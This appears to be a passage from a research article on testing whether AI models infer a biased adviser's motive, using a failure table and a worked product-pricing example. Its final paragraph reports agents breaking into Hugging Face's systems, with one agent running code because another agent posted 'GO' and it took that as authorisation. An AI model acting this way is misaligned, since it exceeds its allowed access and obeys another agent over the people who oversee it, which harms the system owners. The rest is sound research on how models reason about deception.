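| Failure | Example after hearing "buy" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Not inferring the motive | Still puts 70% on an honest adviser | Keep the message, change the adviser's incentives, and ask for or probe the inferred motive |
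| Inferring the motive but not acting on it | Says 77% for the product, but pays as if certain | Compare belief and action in the same case |
| Assuming the wrong sender policy | Says 77% when this seller's policy makes it 85% | State the seller's actual policy and see whether the beliefs change correctly |

Adding a price also tests whether the receiver acts on what it infers. Suppose a good product is worth $100, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $80. Buying is then worthwhile on average only if the product is more than 80% likely to be good. If sellers always say "buy", that likelihood is 77% and the receiver should refuse. If sellers warn against 40% of bad products, a "buy" message raises it to 85% and the receiver should accept. A receiver that gives both percentages correctly but buys in both cases fails this test.

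After a "buy" recommendation, the receiver's beliefs about whether the product is good and whether the adviser is honest also show how it expects a seller to behave, provided it accepts the stated prior and thinks honest advisers always tell the truth. If it gives an 85% probability that the product is good and 59% that the adviser is honest, it expects a seller to recommend every good product and 60% of bad ones. If the probability of honesty is 54% instead, the seller would have to recommend good products more than 130% of the time. This is impossible, so the receiver has made a reasoning error, whatever it assumes about sellers.

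Researchers have tested the first two failures more thoroughly than the third. Wu and colleagues varied the speaker's incentives, while both Kwon and Robinson and colleagues compared what models could recognise with what they did. But Robinson and colleagues instructed their advisers to be either helpful or harmful, and none built up trust before exploiting it. A direct test would compare a receiver that is told the seller follows this pattern with one that has to discover it.

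A real case suggests why a receiver's assumptions about the sender's policy matter. Robinson and colleagues recount an exchange from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not cause unauthorised harm. Another then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code, as though only someone with authority could have written the message.
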